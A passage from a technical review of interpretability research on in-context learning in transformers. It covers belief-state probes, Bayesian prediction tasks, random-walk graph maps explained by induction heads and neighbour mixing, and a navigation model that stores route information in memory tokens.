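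*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports such a test in a transformer trained on sequences from interacting agents. When the researchers replaced one agent's belief, as represented in the residual stream, with a different one, the model's predictions changed to those that followed from the new belief and were almost as accurate as its ordinary predictions. The controls included a replacement designed to have no effect and a comparison with an unrelated sequence. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) proposes further requirements for a claimed set of hidden states. The states should predict transitions that were not used to find them, and intervening on a state should have the specific effects expected of that state. The results should also be compared with those from an untrained transformer.

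*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) tested the idea on more realistic data. The researchers steered a language model through eight hidden states as it wrote, then trained a second model on the resulting text. A linear probe could decode the ideal belief state from the second model, but did poorly on a control model without this training. The control model could still guess the current state better than chance, because ordinary text contains similar variation.

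### Belief states in pretrained language models

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six pretrained language models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, on sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. The language models had to work out the process behind each sequence as well as its current state. The researchers designed 30 of the processes for the study, so the language models are unlikely to have seen them in training. The language models' predictions improved quickly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off.

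The researchers fitted a linear probe for belief states on 1,000 positions chosen at random from the last 5,000 of each sequence, and tested it on the other 4,000. At the best layer, $R^2$ was between 0.83 and 0.99 across the models and processes, but it was very low when the targets were shuffled or random belief states. A random split can make a probe look better than it is, because neighbouring positions share most of their context. Splitting the sequence into separate stretches still gave similar results, except for some versions of one family of processes.

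The models' predictions were good but not ideal, which affects how to interpret these probe results. For most processes, Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as well as a method that looks only at the last two to five letters. Since a belief state usually depends mostly on recent symbols, a model could represent it fairly well without doing the full update. Balcells and colleagues found that intermediate layers often contained better information about the next letter than the model's final output used.

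They also changed the part of the residual stream that the probes had identified. Patching and steering with suitable belief states kept predictions about as good as before, while inserting an unrelated belief state made them much worse, so the language models seem to use this information. But the probes decode only the current belief state, and the model also needs the transition probabilities to update it. It is still unclear where the model keeps these probabilities after estimating them from the earlier letters.

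### Tasks with too many rules to memorise

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) tested small transformers on tasks where they could calculate the ideal prediction at every position. In one task, each sequence has its own secret mapping that pairs 20 inputs one-to-one with 20 outputs. The model sees some of the pairs and must predict the output for a new input. If it has seen 17 pairs, three outputs remain, and the ideal prediction gives each a probability of one third.

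There are 20!, or about 2.4 billion billion, such mappings. Agarwal and colleagues report 100,000 training samples, though their training schedule, which uses new mappings in every batch, implies closer to ten million. Even that would cover only about one in 250 billion of the possible mappings, so the model could not have memorised the ones in the test.

On 2,000 test sequences, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions and the ideal ones averaged 0.00082 nats for inputs that had not yet appeared in the sequence. For repeated inputs, whose outputs the model only had to look up, the divergence was below 0.000001 nats.

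A second task used five-state hidden Markov models, with new probability tables for every sequence. The reported divergence was 0.00011 nats, but that exact figure is doubtful. The paper also gives an average total variation distance, another measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, of 0.018. By a standard inequality, a divergence of 0.00011 nats would limit that distance to about 0.007. The predictions were very close to ideal whichever figure is right.

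The model's predictions also remained fairly accurate on sequences longer than those used in training. The researchers compared the entropy of these predictions, a measure of uncertainty in bits, with the entropy of the ideal ones. The average error was 0.000075 bits at the training length of 20 symbols and 0.029 bits at 50 symbols. A version trained without attention in its top two layers had an error of only 0.0016 bits at 20 symbols but 1.79 bits at 50, so its good fit at the training length was misleading. The later attention layers evidently matter for continuing the updates beyond that length.

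These results rule out recall of a particular mapping, but the model may well have learned a general elimination rule in training, which gives no probability to outputs that have already appeared and divides it equally among the rest. Applying that rule to a new input requires only the set of used outputs, not which input each belongs to. In the hidden Markov task, each sequence begins with a header that contains the probability tables, so the model only has to apply the stored update procedure to them. This is a demanding use of context, but it is different from estimating the tables from the symbols, as the language models of Balcells and colleagues had to do.

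### Models without attention

Agarwal and colleagues also trained two recurrent models on these tasks: Mamba, which adjusts how it updates its state according to each input, and an LSTM, an older design. For comparison, they trained a plain feed-forward network that received the whole sequence at once. A third task tested recall. The models read 16 pairs of arbitrary cues and targets, then had to give the target for one of the cues. There were 256 possible targets, so guessing would be right about 0.4 per cent of the time.

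| Model | Secret mapping, error in bits | Hidden Markov model, error in bits | Recall of 16 pairs, per cent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100 |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8 |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5 |
| Feed-forward network | 1.85 | 0.40 | about chance |

The LSTM could keep a list of used outputs, which only grows, but it could not track a changing belief under new probability tables or look up a pair by its cue. A linear probe for the uncertainty of the ideal belief had an $R^2$ of only 0.004 in the LSTM's last layer, compared with 0.40 in Mamba's. Mamba's internal states also formed five clusters, one for each hidden state.

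Agarwal and colleagues explain these differences by arguing that transformers can accumulate evidence, update a changing belief and look items up by content, while Mamba can do only the first two and LSTMs only the first. The recall results only weakly support such a strict division. Mamba's recall was nearly perfect, though it took 30 passes through the training data where the transformer needed 12. The LSTM's failure is more likely due to training than to limited capacity, since 16 pairs contain only 256 bits, which the 128-number state used here could in principle hold. Lindqvist and Orvieto likewise found that a fixed-size state can hold thousands of pairs after dedicated training. Agarwal and colleagues themselves note that a different starting point for training can improve copying in Mamba.

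Mamba's lead on the hidden Markov task doesn't mean much either, because the transformer in the comparison had an error of 0.049 bits, while the one tuned for this task had an error of 0.000075 bits. Recurrent models can also represent belief states. Shai and colleagues cite work that found the fractal and the other geometry in recurrent networks trained on the same processes. In those experiments, the process stayed the same throughout training, so the network could store the process's probabilities in its weights, whereas the LSTM had to read new ones from every header.

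Dherin and colleagues compared transformers and recurrent networks by calculating the weight change that would have the same effect as the context. In a transformer trained on regression, this change stabilised as they added examples. When they replaced attention with a recurrent layer of similar size, it kept fluctuating. They suggest that this instability explains why standard recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning, although it may equally be a result of the poorer learning.

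### Choosing between kinds of rule

The sequences with secret mappings all follow the same kind of rule. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) tested whether a transformer can also work out which of two kinds of rule a sequence follows. Half of their sequences used an arbitrary mapping of 16 symbols, and the other half used a mapping made up of swaps, so that if 3 maps to 9, then 9 maps to 3.

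Two pairs without a repeated symbol are weak evidence of which kind of rule it is, shifting the odds to only about 1.2 to 1 in favour of swaps. But suppose the third input is the output of the first pair, and it maps back to the first input. A swap mapping guarantees this, whereas an arbitrary mapping has 14 outputs left and would give this one with probability 1/14. The odds rise to about 17 to 1, or a probability of 0.95 for swaps. The ideal prediction averages the predictions of each kind of rule, weighted by these probabilities.

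A transformer with 2.8 million parameters came within 0.011 bits of the ideal uncertainty. When the researchers gave the symbols new meanings in every sequence, the error was 0.009 bits, so the model can't have relied on stored facts about particular symbols. It also distinguished swaps from mappings made of cycles of three, and neither kind is a special case of the other.

The model had much more trouble with arithmetic. In another experiment, the structured mappings added a fixed number to every input and wrapped round after 15. The error was 0.12 bits with ordinary number tokens, but 1.28 bits when the tokens changed meaning in every sequence, even though a header gave their order. A model with 316 million parameters did hardly any better, at 1.17 bits. Arbitrary symbols alone did not cause the difficulty, since the error was only 0.009 bits when their meanings stayed the same throughout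 training.

Dalal and colleagues then trained models on separate parts of the task. One learned to use the header to translate symbols into numbers with 100 per cent accuracy. Another had to translate a symbol, add a number and translate the result back, and was right only 18.6 per cent of the time. In this setting, models could learn a procedure for addition or for reading the header, but they did not learn to combine the two. Even with ordinary numbers, the models failed when the rule was to multiply by one unknown number and add another.

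The successful models had seen both kinds of rule in training, so they may have stored both in their weights and used the context to choose between them and work out the particular mapping. Dalal and colleagues suggest that attention finds swaps by matching the current input with an earlier output and copying the input paired with that output, much as an induction head would, but they did not check this by probing or ablating the models.

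### Recalling a rule and continuing with it

A model that has inferred a rule may need to recall it later. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, using sequences of points in five dimensions. Each sequence has its own hidden matrix, which rotates or reflects each point to give the next. The researchers cut several sequences into segments, mixed the segments together, and labelled each one by the sequence it came from. The labels changed from prompt to prompt. When a label returned, the model had to continue that sequence from where it had stopped.

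To predict the first point after the label, the model has to use the label to find the right sequence. To predict the second point, it can also use the first point, since normally only one of the earlier sequences would have continued to that point. The model learned to predict the second point much earlier in training. With five sequences in the prompt, its predictions of the first point began to improve only after about 25 million training examples.

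Daniels and colleagues then changed the final label to name the wrong sequence. The error on the first point rose sharply, but later predictions were almost as good as with the right label. In a second test, they arranged for all the sequences to continue with the same point, so that the label still revealed which sequence had resumed but the point did not. The model predicted the shared point correctly and then failed on the next one, with an error near 1 instead of about 0.01. It had evidently used the label to predict the shared point, but could not use it well enough to predict the next.

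The model still used the label to some extent after the first point. Late in training, a label it had not seen before made it treat a familiar sequence partly as a new one, which also made its later predictions worse.

The researchers also searched for the smallest set of connections that could make each prediction. Out of nearly 33,000 connections, they found a set of 200 for the first point and a set of 40 for the second, with none in common. The first set had an error of 0.01 on the first point and 0.64 on the second. The second set had an error of 0.32 on the first point and 0.02 on the second. Each set was less accurate than the full model on its own task, and the search used only one arrangement of five sequences, so the pruning may have removed some shared connections. However, the label swaps also suggest separate mechanisms.

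A similar gap appeared in OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose developers published versions from throughout its training. Daniels and colleagues gave it two examples of English phrases with Spanish translations, marked only "X:" and "Y:", and asked for another translation. Early versions were much better at predicting the second token of the translation than the first. Performance on the first token began to improve suddenly after about 50,000 training steps. When the researchers replaced the letters with the names of the languages, the gap disappeared. The early versions could already translate, but the examples alone were not yet enough to make them start.

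## Maps learned from a random walk, and whether the model uses them

Suppose someone writes 16 unrelated words on the squares of a four-by-four grid, then moves at random from square to neighbouring square and calls out the word on each. A listener who can't see the grid can predict the next word by remembering which words have followed the current one before. The listener might also work out the whole grid, which helps with prediction too, but unlike the first method makes it easy to say which word lies two squares to the right of "apple".

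Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR* 2025) gave such sequences to Llama-3.1-8B and found a map of the grid in its internal states. Researchers have since disagreed about whether the model uses this map to make predictions or the map is a side effect of copying.

### How the map appears

Park and colleagues arranged common words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random, so the model could not have known the arrangement from training. They measured accuracy as the total probability the model gave to the current word's neighbours. On this grid a word has three neighbours on average, so guessing among the 16 words gives an accuracy of about 19 per cent.

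To find the map, they recorded the residual stream in one layer, for instance layer 26 of 32, over the latest 50 words of the walk. They did this for 16 walks, each starting on a different square, so that every word occurred. They averaged the states for each word and applied principal component analysis to the 16 averages, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Plotted along the top two directions, the averages formed a slightly distorted grid, which became clearer as the walk got longer. A ring of words and a hexagonal lattice gave similar results.

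Each point in this plot is an average of the model's states at many positions where the same word came after different neighbours, not a state the model had at any one moment.

Park and colleagues measured how well the averages fit the grid with the Dirichlet energy,

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

where $h_i$ is the average state for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar states. For example, take three words in a row, "apple", "bird" and "milk", and suppose each state is a single number. If the numbers are 0, 1 and 2, the energy is $2 \times (1 + 1) = 4$, because the sum counts each pair twice. If "bird" has 2 and "milk" has 1, the energy is $2 \times (4 + 1) = 10$. It would be zero if all three words had the same state, although such states contain no map. Later studies therefore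 divide the energy by the same sum over all pairs of words, here 12, which gives 0.33 and 0.83.

The energy fell as the context grew and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise rapidly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first learns the structure of the graph and then uses it to predict. They proved that if the states minimise the energy without all becoming the same, the top two directions reproduce a standard drawing of the graph. This explains why the plot looks like a grid, but it also means any process that makes neighbours similar enough could produce the same plot.

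They considered copying as an alternative. Their simplest copier is right whenever the current word has already occurred in the context. With $n$ equally frequent words, the probability of this after $l$ words is

$$1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l}$$

For a grid of 25 words, this is 64 per cent after 25 words and 98 per cent after 100. Llama's accuracy rose slowly at first and then faster, which fitted neither this curve nor the curve for a copier that needs two earlier occurrences. Both copiers are perfect once a word has occurred often enough, but real attention heads may need more repetitions before they copy reliably, so the poor fit doesn't rule out copying.

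### Copying and neighbour mixing

Arditi (2026) gives a simpler explanation in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a post in the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR. Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours, so an induction head that copies what followed the current word earlier in the walk will always give a valid answer.

Arditi repeated the experiment on the four-by-four grid and set the outputs of selected heads to zero. Llama has 1,024 heads. The approximate accuracies at the end of the walk were:

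| Heads removed | Accuracy, per cent |
|---|---:|
| None | 90 |
| 32 random heads | 85 |
| 4 induction heads | 60 |
| 32 induction heads | 40 |
| 2 previous-token heads | below 60 |
| 32 previous-token heads | 30 |

Without the 32 induction heads, accuracy fell by more than half, but the map looked much the same. An intact map is therefore not enough for good predictions. Without the 32 previous-token heads, the plot no longer resembled a grid.

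Arditi suggests that the previous-token heads draw the map by accident. They add something of the preceding word to each word's state, and in a random walk the preceding word is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, the state for a word then contains the word itself plus a mixture of its neighbours. To test whether this is enough, Arditi gave each of the 16 words a random vector $e_i$ of 4,096 numbers and mixed in its neighbours once:

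$$\tilde{e}_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of word $i$. Before this step, the plot showed a shapeless cloud. Afterwards it showed a clear grid.

The four words in the middle of the grid have four neighbours each, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Random vectors with this many dimensions have dot products close to zero. If each has length one, then after mixing, two adjacent middle words have a dot product of about $\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 = 0.5$, because each vector contains a quarter of the other. Two diagonal middle words share two neighbours, so their dot product is about $2 \times \tfrac14 \times \tfrac14 = 0.125$. Words three or more steps apart still have dot products close to zero. Similarity therefore falls with distance on the grid, although the calculation used only pairs of neighbours.

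The model's individual states also fit this account. At positions where "math" followed "plane", the state tended to lie between the average states for the two words.

The conference's summary of the post makes the stronger claim that induction circuits fully explain the model's performance. The ablations don't establish this, since accuracy without the 32 induction heads was still about twice the level of guessing and kept rising with more context. Weaker induction heads may account for the remaining accuracy, but Arditi did not test this. Arditi also acknowledges that real heads transform what they copy instead of just adding it, and that previous-token heads are active from the start of the walk, while the map becomes clear only late.

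Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, offer a possible reason for the delay. In their simplified transformer, the states for each word settle around a common value as the context grows, and their distance from it shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the position. Each layer then averages these values over related words, so the map emerges over several layers. The theory also explains why the energy falls without reaching zero. However, it assumes the attention pattern, a generalised form of induction, instead of deriving it. In real models, this pattern accounted for just over 70 per cent of the attention connections.

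### Does changing the map change the prediction?

If the map were only a by-product, changing it should not affect the model's prediction of the next word. Park and colleagues had already run a preliminary test of this. They took the model's state at the last word in the walk and replaced its coordinates along the top two directions with those of another word. The model's most probable next word was then a neighbour of that other word in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent when they changed nothing and 16 per cent when they used a random vector. Changing three directions raised the figure to 68 per cent. But a word's coordinates also help to identify the word, so later attention heads may have retrieved what had followed the other word in the walk, without using the map as a whole.

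In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Ransome (2026) instead deleted a three-dimensional subspace that contained most of the map, which lowered accuracy from 89.4 to 69.5 per cent. Deleting a random three-dimensional subspace left accuracy almost unchanged, at 89.7. Removing 32 copying heads lowered it to 28 per cent, and removing the map's subspace as well lowered it to 20, close to guessing. Ransome concludes that the map is part of how the copying heads contribute to the answer. The random control is weak because three random directions out of 4,096 contain very little of what distinguishes one word from another, whereas the map's three directions contain a great deal.

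Ransome also found that rearranging the same words on the grid moved the map into an almost unrelated subspace. Neighbour mixing would produce this, because each word would have different neighbours mixed into its state.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that copying and a representation of the whole graph work side by side. They gave Llama-3.1-8B walks that alternated between a grid and a ring in segments of 100 tokens. When both graphs used the same 16 words and contributed equally to the walk, the plots showed the grid and the ring in separate directions. The researchers argue that copying would have produced a single blend. They do not report simulating neighbour mixing on the combined walk, which would have tested this claim. A better map should also have lowered their energy measure as the context grew, but for the ring it rose from 0.785 to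 0.828.

They then patched states between 200 pairs of prompts. Each pair had one prompt from each graph, and both prompts ended in the same word. The score measured how much the model preferred that word's neighbours in one graph to its neighbours in the other. Replacing the state at the final position transferred 60 per cent of the difference in score at layer 16, 86 per cent at layer 26 and 99 per cent at layer 30. The late results are unsurprising, because by then the state has to contain most of the prediction.

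To rule out copying, the researchers looked separately at neighbours whose connection to the final word had never occurred in the prompt that received the patch. At layer 30, the patch favoured these neighbours too. However, the patched state came from another prompt of 1,400 tokens, where those connections had probably appeared many times, so the patch could have brought in an answer that the model had copied there.

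Steering gives somewhat better evidence. Kowalyshyn and colleagues subtracted the model's average state on ring walks from its average state on grid walks, then added the resulting vector to its states on new ring walks. At five times its normal strength, this vector moved the score 45 per cent of the way towards the grid. A random vector of the same length moved it by 2 per cent, and a vector computed with shuffled graph labels by −1 per cent. At normal strength, the real vector moved it by only 9 per cent, and it had little effect on connections that the prompt had not shown. The model's states evidently contain information that distinguishes the two graphs and can influence the answer, but this information need not be a map that the model uses to work out new connections.

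In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether the shape formed by a model's states affects its predictions. For questions about days of the week, the states in Llama form a loop. When the researchers moved a state along the loop from Monday to Thursday, the predicted day passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. When they moved it in a straight line, the prediction jumped between days that aren't adjacent. They report similar results for graphs learned from the context. The shape of the states is therefore closely tied to the predictions, though the main experiments used layer 28, near the end of the model, where one would expect a close tie.

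### Test walks that the model has not seen

A more direct way to separate copying from learned structure is to test the model on steps it could not have copied. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma-2-27B in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*. Using a six-by-six grid, they ended the context with a five-word test walk in which no run of four words had appeared earlier. With a long context, the model's predictions clearly favoured neighbours over other words. The results were almost the same when the full test walk had already appeared once near the start of the context.

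The result rules out copying of long stretches, but an ordinary induction head could still explain it. An induction head needs only one earlier occurrence of each pair of words, and Hosseini and colleagues did not withhold the pairs.

In the second experiment, each square of a hidden four-by-four grid stood for a category of four words, such as animals or food. At each step of the walk, the model saw a random word from the current square's category. The researchers kept certain pairs of words from neighbouring squares out of the context and used them only in the test. The model still preferred words from neighbouring squares, though less strongly than when the context had contained the pairs.

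This can't be exact copying, so the model must have generalised from other words on the same squares, but it may have done so without a map. The words on a square had related meanings, which the model knew from training, and some induction heads match similar words as well as identical ones. Such a head could attend from one animal to a different animal earlier in the walk and copy the kind of word that came next. Hosseini and colleagues did no interventions that could distinguish this from using the hidden grid.

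Arditi's experiments show that the model needs the induction circuit for most of its accuracy, and that a map can appear without any process that looks for the overall structure. The intervention studies show that the states containing the map affect the model's prediction of the next word. None of these studies shows the model using the map to find a connection it could not have found by exact or approximate copying.

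### Using the map later, or for a new rule

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, asked whether models can use the map for anything other than continuing the walk. They tested three Gemma 3 models, with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2. They placed the words on grids or lines with 16 or 25 positions. For the lines, the models read random pairs of neighbours instead of a walk.

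In one experiment, the models only had to predict the next word of the walk, sometimes after a short delay. They usually chose a valid neighbour when the walk was at the start of their own reply, where they could continue it directly. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message, where a few formatting tokens separated its last word from the answer. Yet the map was about equally good in both conditions, if anything slightly better in the user's message. Extending the context to 1,500 tokens did not help.

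Induction heads would explain this result well, because after the delay the current token is a formatting mark instead of the last word of the walk. A model that could use its map freely should have had much less trouble.

The other experiment tested whether the models could apply a new rule to the grid. After the walk, they saw up to ten pairs of words linked by a fixed movement, such as two steps down, and had to complete another pair. On the four-by-four grid, they were right about 40 per cent of the time for both one step and two steps down. They generally struggled on the other tasks.

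Even 40 per cent accuracy may have little to do with the map. When the rule is one step down, a model that names any word it has seen next to the given one is right 33 per cent of the time. The two-step rule has only eight possible pairs on this grid, and the prompt contained six of them. If all six were different, they used 12 of the 16 words. One of the remaining four is the word in the question, so guessing among the other three would also be right a third of the time.

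To check whether the rule itself was too hard, Lepori and colleagues gave the models each word's coordinates instead of a walk. Accuracy was usually much higher, and some models exceeded 75 per cent on the four-by-four grid with both rules. The models could therefore learn the rule from examples, but had difficulty applying it to a grid they had to infer.

The researchers also found that the map was less accurate in the model's states for words in the example pairs than in its states for the same words during the walk. Neighbour mixing predicts this too, because a word in the pairs no longer comes straight after one of its grid neighbours.

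They then tested four reasoning models from 2025, which write out intermediate steps before answering: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some did fairly well on lines, but all did very poorly on grids. With the coordinates listed, the two Gemini models were almost always right. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they often recognised a grid of the right size, although the grading did not require them to put the words in the right places. Telling the models the grid's size made their results better, but not perfect. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are not a limit on what reasoning models can do.

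### Worked examples from other grids

Language models may not identify the walk as relevant to the question. Training on ordinary text seldom rewards them for building a map and then using it for something else, unlike the training of navigation models such as Fang and Rajan's.

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, therefore put complete worked examples before the question. Each consisted of a walk, some pairs showing a move of two steps to the right, and the answer. The examples used different arrangements of the words, so the model could not copy an answer from them. The examples improved accuracy in nine models from seven families. The researchers tested three Qwen3 models with up to 32 examples on five kinds of grid, and every model improved on every grid. The examples helped even when their grids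 had a different shape from the one in the question. Lepori and colleagues had tried something similar with three examples and found little benefit, but all three used the same arrangement of words.

Adding worked examples did not improve the map. A linear probe identified which words were neighbours about equally well with any number of examples. But probes trained on prompts with worked examples failed on prompts without them, so the map had moved to different directions in the residual stream.

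To test whether the models used the map, Matsutani and colleagues repeatedly removed the directions their probes had found, retraining the probe each time. As a control, they made equally large changes in the same number of unrelated directions. Removing the map lowered the probability of the right answer more than the control did, and this difference was larger when the prompt contained worked examples. This control is better than Ransome's random subspace because it matches the size of the change. The experiment also uses a task that copying a neighbour can't solve.

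The models therefore seem to use the map at least partly when the prompt shows them how. Lepori and colleagues' word for the map, "inert", describes its role in particular prompts better than its role in general. Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that the map explains only part of the improvement. The examples may also teach a model shortcuts, such as ruling out words that have already appeared in the pairs.

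### Maps of memorised graphs

Models can also form maps of graphs that they have stored in their weights. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2026), Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues trained small models to name a neighbour of a given point in a fixed graph. The prompt contained only the point, so the models had to memorise the connections.

There are two simple ways to do this. A model can give every point an arbitrary vector $\Phi$ and store the connections in a separate matrix $W$, so that the score for $v$ being a neighbour of $u$ is

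$$\Phi(u)^{\top} W\, \Phi(v)$$

This is a lookup table, and the vectors alone contain no information about the graph. Alternatively, the model can omit $W$ and arrange the vectors so that $\Phi(u)^{\top}\Phi(v)$ is large for neighbours. Points that are close in the graph then have similar vectors, even if they never occurred together in training.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that transformers tended towards the second arrangement, although a lookup table would have fitted the training data equally well. The arrangement also seems to help with finding paths. In one type of graph, many separate paths led out from a single starting point. The models memorised all the connections and were trained on complete paths to some of the endpoints. Given one of the other endpoints, they could produce the whole path to it, even in very large graphs. In earlier work, models given a similar graph in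 the prompt had failed at this task.

A map in a model's states may be stored from training, so it is not evidence that the model inferred the map from the context. Park and colleagues could rule out a stored map because they had arranged the words at random. In another of their experiments, a stored map and a new one appeared together. They placed the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order and gave Llama pairs of neighbours from it. The top two directions in the model's states still showed the days in their usual order, while the third and fourth showed the new ring. With enough context, the model's predictions still followed the new order.

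## Storing worked-out results in memory: the case of navigation

Fang and Rajan trained a small transformer specifically to use what it learns about its surroundings, which the language models in the random-walk experiments were not trained to do. The model reads a record of exploratory steps in an unfamiliar environment, then has to choose the best action for reaching a reward from a given place. They concluded that the model works out much of the answer in advance and stores it with the record of steps.

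This is called in-context reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward, updating its weights or a table of estimates. In the in-context version, the model adapts to a new environment only through the information about that environment in its context.

### Familiar layouts with unfamiliar places

Fang and Rajan used two kinds of environment. One was an open five-by-five grid of squares. The other was a maze that branches like a tree from a starting point, the root, so that only one direct route connects any two places.

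Each exploratory step becomes one memory token, which holds the place, the action, the next place and any reward. A separate query token gives the place from which the model must choose an action. A three-layer transformer reads these tokens.

They trained it by decision pretraining, a method from 2023. The researchers know the layout of every training environment, so they can calculate the best action $a^*$ for a query $s$. Training then lowers the loss

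$$-\log \pi(a^* \mid D, s)$$

where $D$ is the record of steps and $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to an action. As Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, explain, the steps in $D$ can come from random wandering, since the right answer comes from the label. An older method, algorithm distillation, instead trains a transformer to imitate the whole learning history of another reinforcement-learning program, including its early mistakes.

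Each square is represented by a list of random numbers that is new in every test environment, so the model can't have stored an instruction such as "go left from here" for a particular square. But it can learn in training what all grids have in common, for instance that going right and then up leads to the same square as going up and then right. It has to find out from the context which random numbers belong to which square and where the reward is.

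### Comparison with Q-learning

Fang and Rajan compared the transformer with Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward from taking action $a$ in place $s$. After a step to place $s'$ with reward $r$, Q-learning makes the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$, the discount factor, makes distant rewards count for less. The expression in brackets is called the temporal-difference error, because it compares an estimate with a slightly later one.

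Suppose four places A, B, C and D lie in a row, with a reward of 1 for entering D. All estimates start at 0, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The first walk from A to D changes only the estimate for the step from C, which becomes 1. On the second walk, the estimate for the step from B becomes 0.9, and on the third, the estimate for the step from A becomes 0.81. Q-learning thus needs three walks before the reward affects the estimate for the step from A.

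The transformer made better use of limited experience than Q-learning. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Q-learning started from scratch in each environment, while the transformer had already trained on many similar ones. The result shows how much this earlier training helps, but not how the model uses it.

The model could also take shortcuts, choosing a more direct route than its exploration had shown. It did so in over 60 per cent of the grid tests, compared with 2 per cent expected by chance. Plain Q-learning has no basis for preferring a step it has never tried, but a model that encodes where squares lie on the grid can use their positions to identify two as neighbours, even if the exploration never went directly from one to the other.

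The random numbers that encode the squares may have helped with this. In the main grid experiments, nearby squares had similar encodings, so a model could partly judge distance by comparing them. Fang and Rajan therefore also tested unrelated encodings, with which the model has to work out the arrangement of the squares from the steps.

### Values that look like distances

The transformer might still have been doing something like Q-learning internally. If so, its internal states should hold the value of each place, which is the discounted reward available from there. Fang and Rajan could decode value from the model, but the pattern did not fit this explanation well.

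In the grids, the decoded value followed the straight-line distance to the reward. In an open grid, a place's true value depends on the number of moves to the reward, which usually rises with straight-line distance. A probe can therefore predict value quite well from a distance that the model computed for some other purpose. But moves and straight-line distance don't always match. A square four columns to the left of the reward and a square two columns to the left and two rows down are both four moves away. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1, both have a value of about 0.73, but their straight-line distances are 4 and about 2.8.

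In the mazes, straight-line distance doesn't help with navigation, because two places can be close together but on different branches. Fang and Rajan could decode value only within a few steps of the reward. A model that chose actions by comparing values would need values throughout the maze, since the query can be anywhere.

### No search along the route at decision time

The other standard explanation is that the model plans, using the recorded connections to build a route from the query to the reward when it has to decide. It would need information about the places in between. If the route goes from A through B and C to D, then when the model processes the query at A, it would have to use the memory tokens that show how B leads to C and C to D.

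Fang and Rajan first tested this with attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to an output. The memory tokens for intermediate places did not contribute in the way they would if the model were tracing the route. They then masked the query's attention to these tokens, and the model could still choose the right action, so the query evidently doesn't need to attend to them.

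The intermediate steps may still have influenced other memory tokens in earlier layers. The experiments are therefore evidence against planning at the moment of decision, but not against planning in advance. The alternative Fang and Rajan propose for the mazes looks rather like planning in advance.

### An angle in the grid, a marked route in the maze

For the grids, they propose the following algorithm:

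1. The model combines the exploratory steps to give each place a position on the grid. Different environments use the same internal coordinates, even though their random encodings have nothing in common.
2. It uses the positions of a place and of the reward to find the angle from one to the other.
3. It chooses the action that points most nearly in that direction.

If the reward is three columns to the right of the query and one row up, the angle is about 18 degrees above horizontal, so the model should go right. It doesn't need any information about the squares on the way. This also explains the shortcuts, because the angle is the same whether or not the exploration included the direct route. The algorithm depends on the grid being open, because a wall between the query and the reward could make the direction closest to that angle a dead end.

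An angle would be useless in a branching maze, where the way to a nearby place may lead back through the root. For the mazes, Fang and Rajan propose a different algorithm:

1. The model finds the exploratory steps that lie on the direct route from the root to the reward, and tags them in memory.
2. If the query is on this route, the model takes the tagged step towards the reward.
3. If not, it goes back towards the root.

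Suppose the root leads to A and B, A leads to C and D, and the reward is just beyond D. The model tags the steps from the root to A, from A to D, and from D to the reward. At A, it follows the tag to D. No step from C or B is tagged, so it goes back from C to A, or from B to the root, and follows the tags from there.

This is always the best choice, because in a tree the only way out of a wrong branch is back the way one came. The model can therefore choose correctly from every place without storing a value or working out a separate route for each one. It also needs to tag the route only once, since the tags don't depend on where the query is.

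### Where the model keeps the results

The main evidence for this account comes from the memory tokens. In the grids, Fang and Rajan could decode position and the angle to the goal from these tokens. In the mazes, they could decode whether a step belonged to the route from root to reward. A single exploratory step does not contain information about the route unless it reaches the reward. For example, a step from A to D belongs to the route only because of where the reward is, so its token must have received that information from other tokens.

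If the memory tokens already contain the tags when the model processes the query, the model can look up the query's place and find the result there. With only the raw steps in memory, it would have to put the route together while processing the query.

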